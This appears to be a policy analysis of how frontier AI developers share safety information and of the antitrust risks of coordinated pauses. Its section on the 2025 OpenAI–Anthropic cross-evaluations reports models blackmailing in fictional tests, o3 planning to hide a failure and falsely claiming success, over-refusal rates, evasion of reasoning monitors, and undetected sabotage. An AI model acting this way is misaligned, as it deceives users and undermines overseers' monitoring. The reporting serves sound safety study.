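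None of this shows how much safety research would have been lost if fewer developers had released their weights. Researchers might have studied older models instead, or companies might have made some of the same discoveries privately. After the American government began to study open models in 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the arguments about them and concluded there was too little evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks.

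### Which information helps rivals most

The evidence supports treating different kinds of information differently, though it is much stronger for some than for others:

| Information | Likely help to rivals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Methods for training more capable models** | Large | Others reproduced part of R1's training within days |
| **Weights, or large numbers of a model's answers** | Large | Small models trained on R1's answers came close to it on one mathematics test |
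| **Methods for making models follow people's wishes** | Often large | Human feedback made chatbots more useful |
| **Defences against misuse** | Probably small | Some defences make models harder to attack without making them more capable |
| **Weaknesses in safeguards** | Small | They help attackers more than competitors |
| **Reports of incidents or safety practices** | Probably small | Developers can often leave out how they trained the model |

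Publishing weaknesses requires care, even though it does little to help rivals. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes would have been much less useful to attackers if they had become public only after users installed them. The same reasoning supports Google DeepMind's reported practice of telling a rival about a flaw before publishing it.

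Research on how to supervise models more capable than people is harder to classify as mainly helping safety or mainly speeding up rivals. It may become essential for safety, but Ren and colleagues found that researchers often tested it with benchmarks that mostly measure capability, and that work under this heading had come to include ways of improving models at mathematics. Methods for seeing inside models could likewise help developers detect deception or build better products.

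The most important missing evidence is a record of how developers used one another's safety research. Nobody has taken a representative sample of published safety techniques and found out how many rivals used them to make models safer, how many used them to make models more capable, and how many would have discovered them anyway. Developers have much of this information, since they know which papers their engineers relied on, but they have commercial reasons to withhold it.

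## What competing developers have shared when they worked together

No developer has published a record of what it shared with competitors, but several have described what they gave competitors when they worked together on safety. These cases help test the claim that cooperative developers tend to share more than others. The strongest evidence for the claim would be companies that started cooperating and then shared information they had previously kept private. It would be weakened if companies cooperated for years and exchanged only public information.

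### Warnings about threats and weaknesses

Leading AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023 to work together on safety and security. Its director, Meserole (2026), lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about risks (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

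The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", or ways to get around a model's safeguards. It also covers threats from people who try to access a model without authorisation or tamper with it, and "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies choose whether to share, and only members receive the information. The Forum's description doesn't mention weights, training methods or product plans.

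The Forum spent about a year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what the companies could exchange and what legal protection they needed. It also experimented with a modest form of sharing, which mainly meant bringing findings that members were publishing anyway to the people who could use them. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

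The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 its members had gone further and shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" requests about biology and hacking, which may come from either a researcher or an attacker. It planned to share some tools that were too sensitive to release publicly. Of the known cases, this one best supports the claim that cooperation does not require openness, because the companies seem to be giving competitors material they would not publish.

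Competitors have good reason to exchange warnings. Suppose each of the six members finds 20 weaknesses a year, no two find the same ones, and half of each company's discoveries also affect the others' models. A company that works alone can fix 20 weaknesses a year, while one that also hears from the other five can fix 70. Telling a rival about a jailbreak does little to help it build a more capable model. But a company that contributes nothing can still fix 70, so each has some incentive to listen without contributing. Outsiders can't tell whether any member does this.

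The main public evidence that the exchange works comes from the Forum itself, which has an interest in presenting the exchange as a success. The Forum has not said how many warnings its members exchanged, or identified a flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it. Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because details could help attackers. A comment on an AI safety discussion site, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public either, so outsiders can't see whether or how the Forum enforces it.

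It is also unclear how much the members tell one another about dangerous capabilities. The Forum says they have shared all three kinds of information, but the examples it gives are only of weaknesses and safety procedures. A warning that a new model can design weapons would also reveal how advanced the model is, and in the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing this can make competitors less careful. Companies might therefore be more reluctant to share these warnings than to share jailbreaks.

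In May 2026, more than a year after the members signed the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer rules and protections to encourage responsible sharing. This suggests that companies with a working channel may still hold back because they are unsure what they can safely share. The Forum also wants to try sharing with non-member AI companies.

The comment about the Forum suggests that companies may be more willing to show unpublished safety research to competitors than to the public, because there is less risk of bad publicity. If so, they could also use the channel to share alarming findings with the developers best able to act on them, but the public would not learn of the danger.

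### Sharing to prevent copying

In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly began using the Forum to protect their models from "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model without permission. A blog post also called *Frontier Model Forum* says the three companies are sharing methods for detecting it and information about users who break their terms of service. They are mainly concerned about Chinese competitors.

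The evidence for this exchange is weaker than for the 2025 agreement. The post calls it an announcement by the companies but relies on press reports, including one by Bloomberg, so it doesn't establish what the companies themselves confirmed. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* connects the exchange with the 2025 agreement, which also covers unauthorised access to models.

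The companies would have a practical reason to help one another. Someone who wants to copy a model needs a large number of answers, and can spread the requests over many accounts at several companies so that no account looks suspicious. If one company notices a group of accounts sending unusual requests, it can tell the others how it recognized them without explaining how it trained its own model.

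If the reports are accurate, three rivals became more open with one another so that they could give other developers less, so their cooperation isn't evidence of a general move towards openness. It resembles Karnofsky's advice to share only with careful developers, but the companies have a commercial reason to exclude others, because copying threatens their sales even when the copier is careful. Copying can also spread dangerous abilities without the original safeguards, so the companies' commercial and safety motives are hard to separate.

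### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of dangerous behaviour. Each used tests it had developed for its own models. They showed each other their results to avoid misunderstandings, then published them on the same day in August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All these models were already on sale, and each company used the other's through its public API. The companies also relaxed some of the external filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that the tests could show how the models themselves behaved.

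Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user in thousands of simulated conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic expected to help with obviously harmful plans, such as making bombs or attacking a sporting event, when their instructions encouraged compliance. A simple, direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. Bowman and colleagues judged that o3 was often as well behaved as Anthropic's best public models, or better. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

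OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were especially good at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. On questions of fact, without access to the web, they made fewer false statements than o3 and o4-mini but declined to answer far more often. In one of these tests, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers. Some results from the two reports are:

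| What the company tested | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusing requests that carry little risk** | Anthropic | o3 did this in about 4% of difficult conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4 in less than 1% |
| **Blackmailing someone in a fictional scenario** | Anthropic | o3 did so 9% of the time and o4-mini 1% |
| **Keeping a password secret** | OpenAI | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
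| **Answering factual questions without the web** | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time |
| **Deceiving people in 13 artificial tasks, with 100 attempts at each** | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI considered these comparisons exact. Anthropic's software was built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes using its tools in about 6% of all conversations. OpenAI had designed most of its deception tasks to catch out its own smaller models, and its automatic grader sometimes marked Claude's more nuanced refusals as failures. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that these grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and its own reasoning models on one jailbreak test. A company testing an unfamiliar model can easily mistake a problem with its test for a problem with the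 model.

The main new information from the joint tests by Anthropic and OpenAI was the results, which the companies shared with the public as well as each other. They exchanged no weights or training methods, and Anthropic could not test GPT-5, which OpenAI released shortly before the reports came out. Any customer could have run many of the same tests, though not with the filters relaxed.

Publishing the results took some goodwill, because each company reported tests on which its rival did better. OpenAI wrote that o3 made more false statements than Claude. Anthropic wrote that its models were better than OpenAI's at carrying out sabotage without a monitor noticing, although it attributed most of the difference to general ability and the limits of its software. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has reportedly been reluctant to publish findings that made its Gemini models look bad.

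It is harder to say whether the exercise made any model safer. Both companies soon reported progress on some of the problems, but they had already been working on them. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing priorities, and some of the more unusual tests gave it additional confirmation. Anthropic said the exercise taught it about limitations in its own models and helped it improve its tests.

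Anthropic also expected such close collaboration to remain a small part of its safety testing. Organising it took a lot of work, and testers did better with models they knew well. Bowman and colleagues thought releasing the tests might be more practical, so that any developer or outside evaluator could use them, and Anthropic had begun to do this. Publishing tests could partly replace working together, which complicates the idea that cooperation leads to openness. Anthropic's experience of cooperating may have strengthened its case for publishing, but the published tests are useful even to developers that never cooperate with it.

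The two companies later discussed a more formal arrangement. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies and their lawyers had worked on a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary, says each would have tested the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data. According to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had concluded the agreement before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment.

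If the report is right, the companies were trying with these terms to cooperate while limiting what they learn from each other. The promise not to keep data would reduce spillover, meaning the use of shared information for another purpose, such as training a competing model. But the agreement would not have covered the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack. Elon Musk suggested in September that competing laboratories review one another's models before release. That would address this gap but require much more trust.

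### A joint paper on models' written reasoning

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI laboratories also published a joint paper in 2025 on monitoring what models write as they reason. Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a person or another AI system can read this text for signs that the model intends to deceive its users. OpenAI's summary of the paper describes this monitoring as fragile but effective.

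OpenAI's tests of Claude suggest why monitoring a model's reasoning for deception might be fragile. When o3 planned to lie, its reasoning usually made this obvious. Asked to write a program that could sort a million numbers in under a millisecond, it recognised that this was impossible, considered writing tests that would hide the failure, and then claimed complete success. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was harder to interpret because it often avoided words associated with lying, even when the model went on to deceive someone.

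The paper shares an idea about safety with everyone, including developers whose researchers did not contribute. It could also help with a collective action problem. A developer whose model performed better when reasoning in a form people couldn't read would be tempted to allow it, even if all the developers preferred to keep their models' reasoning readable. A joint paper can show each company that researchers elsewhere take the same risk seriously. But like the open letter on pacing AI development, it does not bind the researchers' employers.

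The companies agreed that this reasoning is important but did not give each other all of it. OpenAI's report on the joint exercise quotes passages of Claude's reasoning, while Anthropic was unable to use tests that rely on models' private reasoning. A full record of a model's reasoning would also help anyone trying to copy the model, so a developer could have a commercial motive to withhold text that a safety researcher would want to read.

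### Plans for a common standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing common safety standards since July 2026. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, who proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as writing that it would need substantial funding, mostly from the industry. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees stockbrokers in the United States, and wanted the government to supervise the new organisation.

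An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed on 15 September that the talks had been going on since Hassabis made his proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would work with others on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and that these should complement mandatory safeguards, not replace them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

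Most of what is public about the planned organisation comes from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives its tentative name and says the companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled because a draft executive order lacked support within the Trump administration. Stan's outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified The Information's report.

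*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article by 李 based on The Information's report, gives the fullest account of the plan. The Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the organisation should test models itself, or how it would divide this work with CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, which already does some testing.

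It also had not settled who could join. The Standards Authority would decide which models were powerful enough to need assessment. The sources did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models, though their later models might qualify. Some people in the industry worry that those developers would then have little say in the rules.

The companies were considering several people for chief executive, chair or scientific adviser. They included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list, so it is better evidence of the kind of organisation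 they want than of who will lead it.

There was no credible public report of a launch by early December 2026. If OpenAI's account is right, the three companies have cooperated for several months without any sign that they have given one another models, research or test results. This shows that companies can work towards common rules by discussing only the rules, but it isn't a clear counterexample to the claim, because the talks are private. If the Standards Authority later requires developers to report incidents, they may share more, but someone would have to decide whether rivals see those reports or only the Authority does.

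A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another institution. That doubt is reasonable until the Standards Authority has a way to enforce its rules, and none was public when Stan described the plan.

Developers can also make the same promise without exchanging much. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December 2026 the White House said the companies in its voluntary accord had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. By the end of January, a committee of each company's board would aim to review the company's compliance. None of the milestones requires the companies to tell one another anything. In the separate "Paris call", ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, did promise to disclose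 their most advanced models' capabilities and risks and to give early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

### How far the cases support the claim

In the public cases, competitors shared information about risks and test results more readily than methods for training powerful models. None of the accounts describes one leading developer privately giving another its weights. Von Hippel's steelmakers would have made roughly the same choices, since a warning about a jailbreak is useful to a competitor but rarely vital to the company that gives it.

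The Forum's members exchange information about threats partly because that is what their agreement covers. A US Senate bill that would exempt some sharing from competition law is similarly narrow. According to Claims Journal, it covers loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Developers that cooperated on something else might share other things.

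Known cases are also a biased sample, since participants announced some and insiders leaked others. Successful private exchanges may never become public, so developers may share methods more often than the known cases suggest, for example through the informal conversations that the developer from Ai2 described. But refusals to share are also hard to observe, and companies have more reason to publicise an exchange than a request they turned down. The known cases could therefore understate or exaggerate how much cooperating developers share.

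Even a complete list of exchanges would not show that cooperation caused them, because an alarming event such as the attack on Hugging Face can make companies more willing both to work together and to share warnings. Comparing the Forum's members with similar companies outside it would help, but nobody has published such a comparison. Willingness to publish is evidently a different trait from willingness to work with competitors on safety. DeepSeek released R1 without being a member. Meta, which has also released open models, belongs to the Forum, yet Zuckerberg publicly opposed a plan for a joint government and industry regulator, according to 李.

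The cases suggest that developers that work together on safety tell one another some things about risks that they might otherwise have kept private. They do not show that these developers become more open about the rest of their work, and the reported exchange about copying would make them less open to outsiders.

| Case | What they shared, and with whom | What they kept back | What came of it | Evidence |
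|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025** | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, with members | Anything outside these categories; the agreement's full text is private | Shared jailbreaks and safety procedures, guidance and test data | The Forum's own statements |
| **Exchange about copying, 2026** | Detection methods and information about rule-breaking users, among three companies | Their models' answers, from anyone trying to copy them | Unknown | Second-hand accounts of press reports |
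| **OpenAI and Anthropic's tests, 2025** | Access to models already on sale, with some filters relaxed; results, with everyone | Weights, training methods and unreleased models | Two public reports and some improvements to tests | Both companies' reports |
| **Talks on a binding testing agreement, 2026** | Access to commercial models, under the proposed terms | Unreleased models | Unclear whether they concluded it | Unnamed sources; both companies declined to comment |
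| **Joint paper on written reasoning, 2025** | An argument for monitoring reasoning, with everyone | Some models' private reasoning, at least in the 2025 tests | A public position that does not bind the companies | OpenAI's description |
| **Standards Authority for Frontier AI, 2026** | Ideas for common standards, among three companies | Unknown | No known launch by early December | OpenAI confirms the talks; unnamed sources describe the plan |

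## Whether cooperation among leading developers harms those left out

Companies that cooperate may be colluding against everyone else. If the leading AI developers all delay their next models, none of them falls behind the others, but their customers, who have few alternatives, have to wait for better products. The delay may also protect those customers, and many other people, from a dangerous system. The public gains if the delay removes enough danger to justify the wait.

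Suppose that a six-month delay costs customers $3 billion in lost benefits. If it lowers the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point, it saves the public $5 billion on average, which is more than the delay costs. If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, it saves $0.5 billion on average, and the public is worse off. The companies might agree to the delay in both cases, because they could spend less on research and keep selling their existing models. Their willingness to cooperate is therefore weak evidence that the delay would benefit the public.

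Investments between developers can add to the temptation, because a company with a stake in its rival has less reason to compete for the rival's customers. Microsoft, which develops its own models, owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Bostrom, however, also saw advantages in developers owning shares in one another.

### Agreements to limit output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements, including those to fix prices, rig bids or limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts could put a coordinated pause in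 this category, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

The per se rule applies to "naked" restrictions, which serve no purpose except to limit competition. Courts are more lenient if a restriction supports a legitimate joint project, as Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* explains. The wording and structure of an agreement therefore matter. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts an agreement to slow down together with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the research agreement much more favorably, though it might not slow any of the companies down.

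Even under the rule of reason, a court might not count safety as a benefit. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with the companies. But they would still risk years of litigation, damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, and lawsuits from state governments even if federal officials approved of the pause.

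Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until they can meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause, and Felstead compares several versions. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because there is no agreement. A formal pact is the riskiest. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product.

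Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

### Exchanges of information

Rivals can also get into trouble by sharing too much information. If each knows what the others will charge or when they will release a product, they may be able to avoid competing without agreeing to do so.

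Using an intermediary does not necessarily solve the problem. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two federal appeals court decisions about software that recommends prices to competing sellers. In both, the plaintiffs' case depended on whether the software pooled the sellers' private information. Competitors also need to be careful when comparing their performance through a third party. *DOJ-Agri Stats Settlement Offers Key Benchmarking Lessons* (Katerberg and Ortega Alvarez, 2026) draws guidance on this from a September settlement between the Department of Justice and Agri Stats, a company that compiles data from competing meat producers.

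An evaluator that works for several AI developers could raise similar concerns if it told one company about another's unreleased models. It would be safer to tell rivals only whether a company had kept its promises. But if the companies had promised one another to limit output, sharing less information would not make those promises lawful.

Federal guidelines issued in 2000 by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used to give competitors some certainty about what they could do together by describing two "safety zones". The agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20% of any affected market, or joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. Neither zone protected agreements that were illegal per se. The leading AI developers would probably have exceeded the first zone's market-share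 limit, and an agreement to pause that was not part of a wider collaboration would have fallen outside both zones.

The agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chairman, said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to AI Central. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) describes the revision as still under way in July, and in October the Department of Justice was reportedly still considering updated guidance.

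In the meantime, companies have a few narrower sources of reassurance. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. The statement covered technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, rather than prices, output or strategic plans, so it may protect a warning about a vulnerability but not a conversation about how fast to develop AI. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan in advance. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial.

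In the European Union, authorities do not have to prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown reports that in cases about pricing software, an exchange of information can be enough. The European Commission also pursues conduct other than attempts to raise prices. In 2020 it fined several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, a total of €260 million for aligning their positions before negotiating with sellers. AI developers who told one another their release plans could face an investigation in Europe even if none had promised to delay anything. EU law permits some restrictive agreements that improve products or technology, but consumers must get a fair share of the benefit and enough competition must remain.

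### Four ways to work together

Applied to AI developers, the American rules suggest the following levels of risk:

| What the developers do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish a safety method to everyone** | Low | Each company decides alone, and outsiders can use the method too |
| **Exchange test results privately** | Low for technical warnings, higher for results about unreleased models | Warnings help companies fix flaws, but other results may reveal their plans |
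| **Exchange planned release dates** | High | Each company learns how long it can wait without losing customers to the others |
| **Agree to slow training** | Highest | A court may treat the agreement as a limit on output |

More openness lowers the risk in the first two cases. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they published their results, so smaller developers could learn from them too. If they had kept the results private, other developers could have complained that the exchange gave the two companies an unfair advantage.

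The effect of sharing a release date depends on who is told. Announcing it publicly helps customers plan, while telling only rivals helps them decide when they can safely wait. Even a public statement may cause trouble if it also works as an offer, such as a company's announcement that it will delay a model if its rivals do the same.

Companies that are open about an agreement to slow down can give others evidence to sue them. On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the consumers claim the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and that they relied on executives' public statements and press reports, without any leaked documents.

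The consumers allege that Amodei's September essay was the offer and that other executives' replies were acceptance. They cite his request for legal permission as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, but they do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns. Executives who endorse one another's ideas in public have not necessarily agreed to act on them.

Keeping an agreement secret would make it harder to discover but no more lawful. Still, the lawsuit gives companies a reason to say less in public about when they would slow down, which could make it harder for rivals and the public to hold them to their commitments. Anthropic's published policy of delaying under certain conditions is probably legally safer than a contract, because Anthropic can change it without anyone's consent. But if several companies adopted matching policies, a plaintiff could argue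 that they were carrying out an agreement.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei had recognised that parts of his plan were "legally challenging". He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. According to Holland & Knight, he suggested that companies could coordinate limits on computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Any of these limits could restrict the products companies bring to market, so he had good reason to worry about competition law.

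Chris Lehane of OpenAI said he saw no need for a waiver to continue the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Stan reports that Altman did not intend to wait for one either. Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because talking about safety is much less risky for the companies than agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI.

Several current and former officials also think existing law allows companies to work together on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Department of Justice's antitrust division under Biden, said that competition law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, invited developers with specific concerns to meet him. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. But none of this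 guarantees that a court would accept an agreement to slow down.

Ferguson was less welcoming. Speaking in a personal capacity and without naming Anthropic, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption from competition law. He said they were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

He objects to combining regulation with cooperation among large companies. Suppose a new law requires audits that cost $20 million a year. This is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. The audits would therefore make it harder for small companies to challenge large ones. If the large companies could also agree on how quickly to improve their products, they would face less competition from one another.

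Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes a similar argument about outside evaluators. When Anthropic admits evaluators voluntarily, it takes on a burden that its rivals don't. If governments require every leading company to admit them, the rivals share that burden, so Anthropic could profit from regulation it helped to design. But a company sincerely trying to escape a collective action problem would also ask the government to bind its competitors, so the request alone isn't enough to infer Anthropic's motive. A selfish company might also still propose a good rule.

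Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the leading developers of trying to form a cartel. He accepts that AI needs safeguards, but says the rules shouldn't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he compares the proposal to the American government's treatment of credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three agencies official status without publishing criteria for others to earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and they gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis.

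This is a good warning about conflicts of interest and closed lists of approved evaluators. It applies most directly to the leading companies' plan for a body that would certify AI auditors, and less to whether developers may agree to slow down, since the rating agencies never asked to do that. Gomez also has an interest in the outcome, because Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he wants solutions to come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry.

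Mark Zuckerberg opposed a joint government and industry regulator and would instead have each company answer for its own products. This approach avoids the legal problem, because a company that delays a model on its own has made no agreement. It also lets customers choose a more careful supplier. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that making companies pay for the harm they cause may be fairer to start-ups than requiring audits, since liability depends on what a product does.

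A company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, and it still has to keep up with less careful rivals. To address this, Amodei proposed in November keeping existing liability and adding regulation. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits.

A law requiring developers to slow down would largely remove the need for a waiver because, as Felstead points out, companies are not conspiring when they obey a legal requirement. This favours the legislation Amodei proposed in November over a private agreement. However, Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A law could still create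 the barriers to smaller companies that worry Ferguson, depending on which developers it covered and what it required of them.

The companies had not settled the matter by November. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from both lawmakers and regulators. The Senate bill on sharing information about threats is much narrower than the exemption the companies sought. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors in mid-November whether existing law could handle an agreement to slow down.

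### Open terms and open membership

Publishing the terms of an agreement would let outsiders check whether it was about safety. For example, a rule against training models that fail a hacking test is clearly connected to danger, while a rule against releasing more than one model a year looks more like a way to protect sales. But publishing a restriction does not make it lawful or shorten the delay it causes for customers.

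Admitting newcomers would partly answer Gomez, because smaller developers could not complain that the leaders had shut them out. It would not help customers, and could leave them worse off. A pause works best when every developer joins, but then no competitor is left outside it to offer customers a better product.

Newcomers also need some influence over the rules. AI Central notes that a company which helps set a safety threshold can affect when a competitor's model is allowed to pass it. If the leaders write the tests around their own systems before inviting others to join, they could make compliance much cheaper for themselves. Mondaq advises companies to define their collaboration narrowly, keep making their own business decisions, adopt safeguards on participation and governance, and consider whom the arrangement might exclude. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would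 also spare most small developers the cost of compliance.

Developers can have good reasons to exclude others. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives its members access to Mythos Preview, a model not available to the public, so that they can find security flaws in important infrastructure. AI Central cites an April ProMarket article which argued that the arrangement could violate the Sherman Act. A company outside the group might reasonably want the model to protect its own systems, but giving it to everyone would also give it to attackers. In such cases, it would be better for someone without a commercial interest to decide who gets access.

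### Developers outside the agreement

Developers who stay outside an agreement can also undermine it. Suppose the leaders are four months ahead of the best open-weight models and stop training for six months. If developers of open models continue at the same speed, they catch up after four months and are two months ahead by the end. If the leaders instead work at half speed, they keep a shrinking lead for eight months. The followers would probably slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' models, so these figures may exaggerate how quickly they would catch up. A long pause by the leaders alone would still risk putting less careful developers in front.

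This gives the leaders a safety reason to want everyone covered, but they also have a commercial one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule restricting open models would protect both the pause and the leaders' profits. To justify it, the leaders would need evidence that the particular models were dangerous, not just that they were catching up.

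Chinese developers are harder to bring in because American law can't compel them to slow down. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while also restricting its access to advanced chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called this plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If the two governments hold these views, the United States could see a pause among American companies as helping China, and China could suspect that an invitation to join was meant to hold it back.

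The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled a two-player race. The players' choices depend on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how likely they think it is that the prize exists. In some cases, both prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, so better verification could help. In others, the leader would pause but the follower would use the time to catch up, and reassurance about the leader's conduct would not stop the follower.

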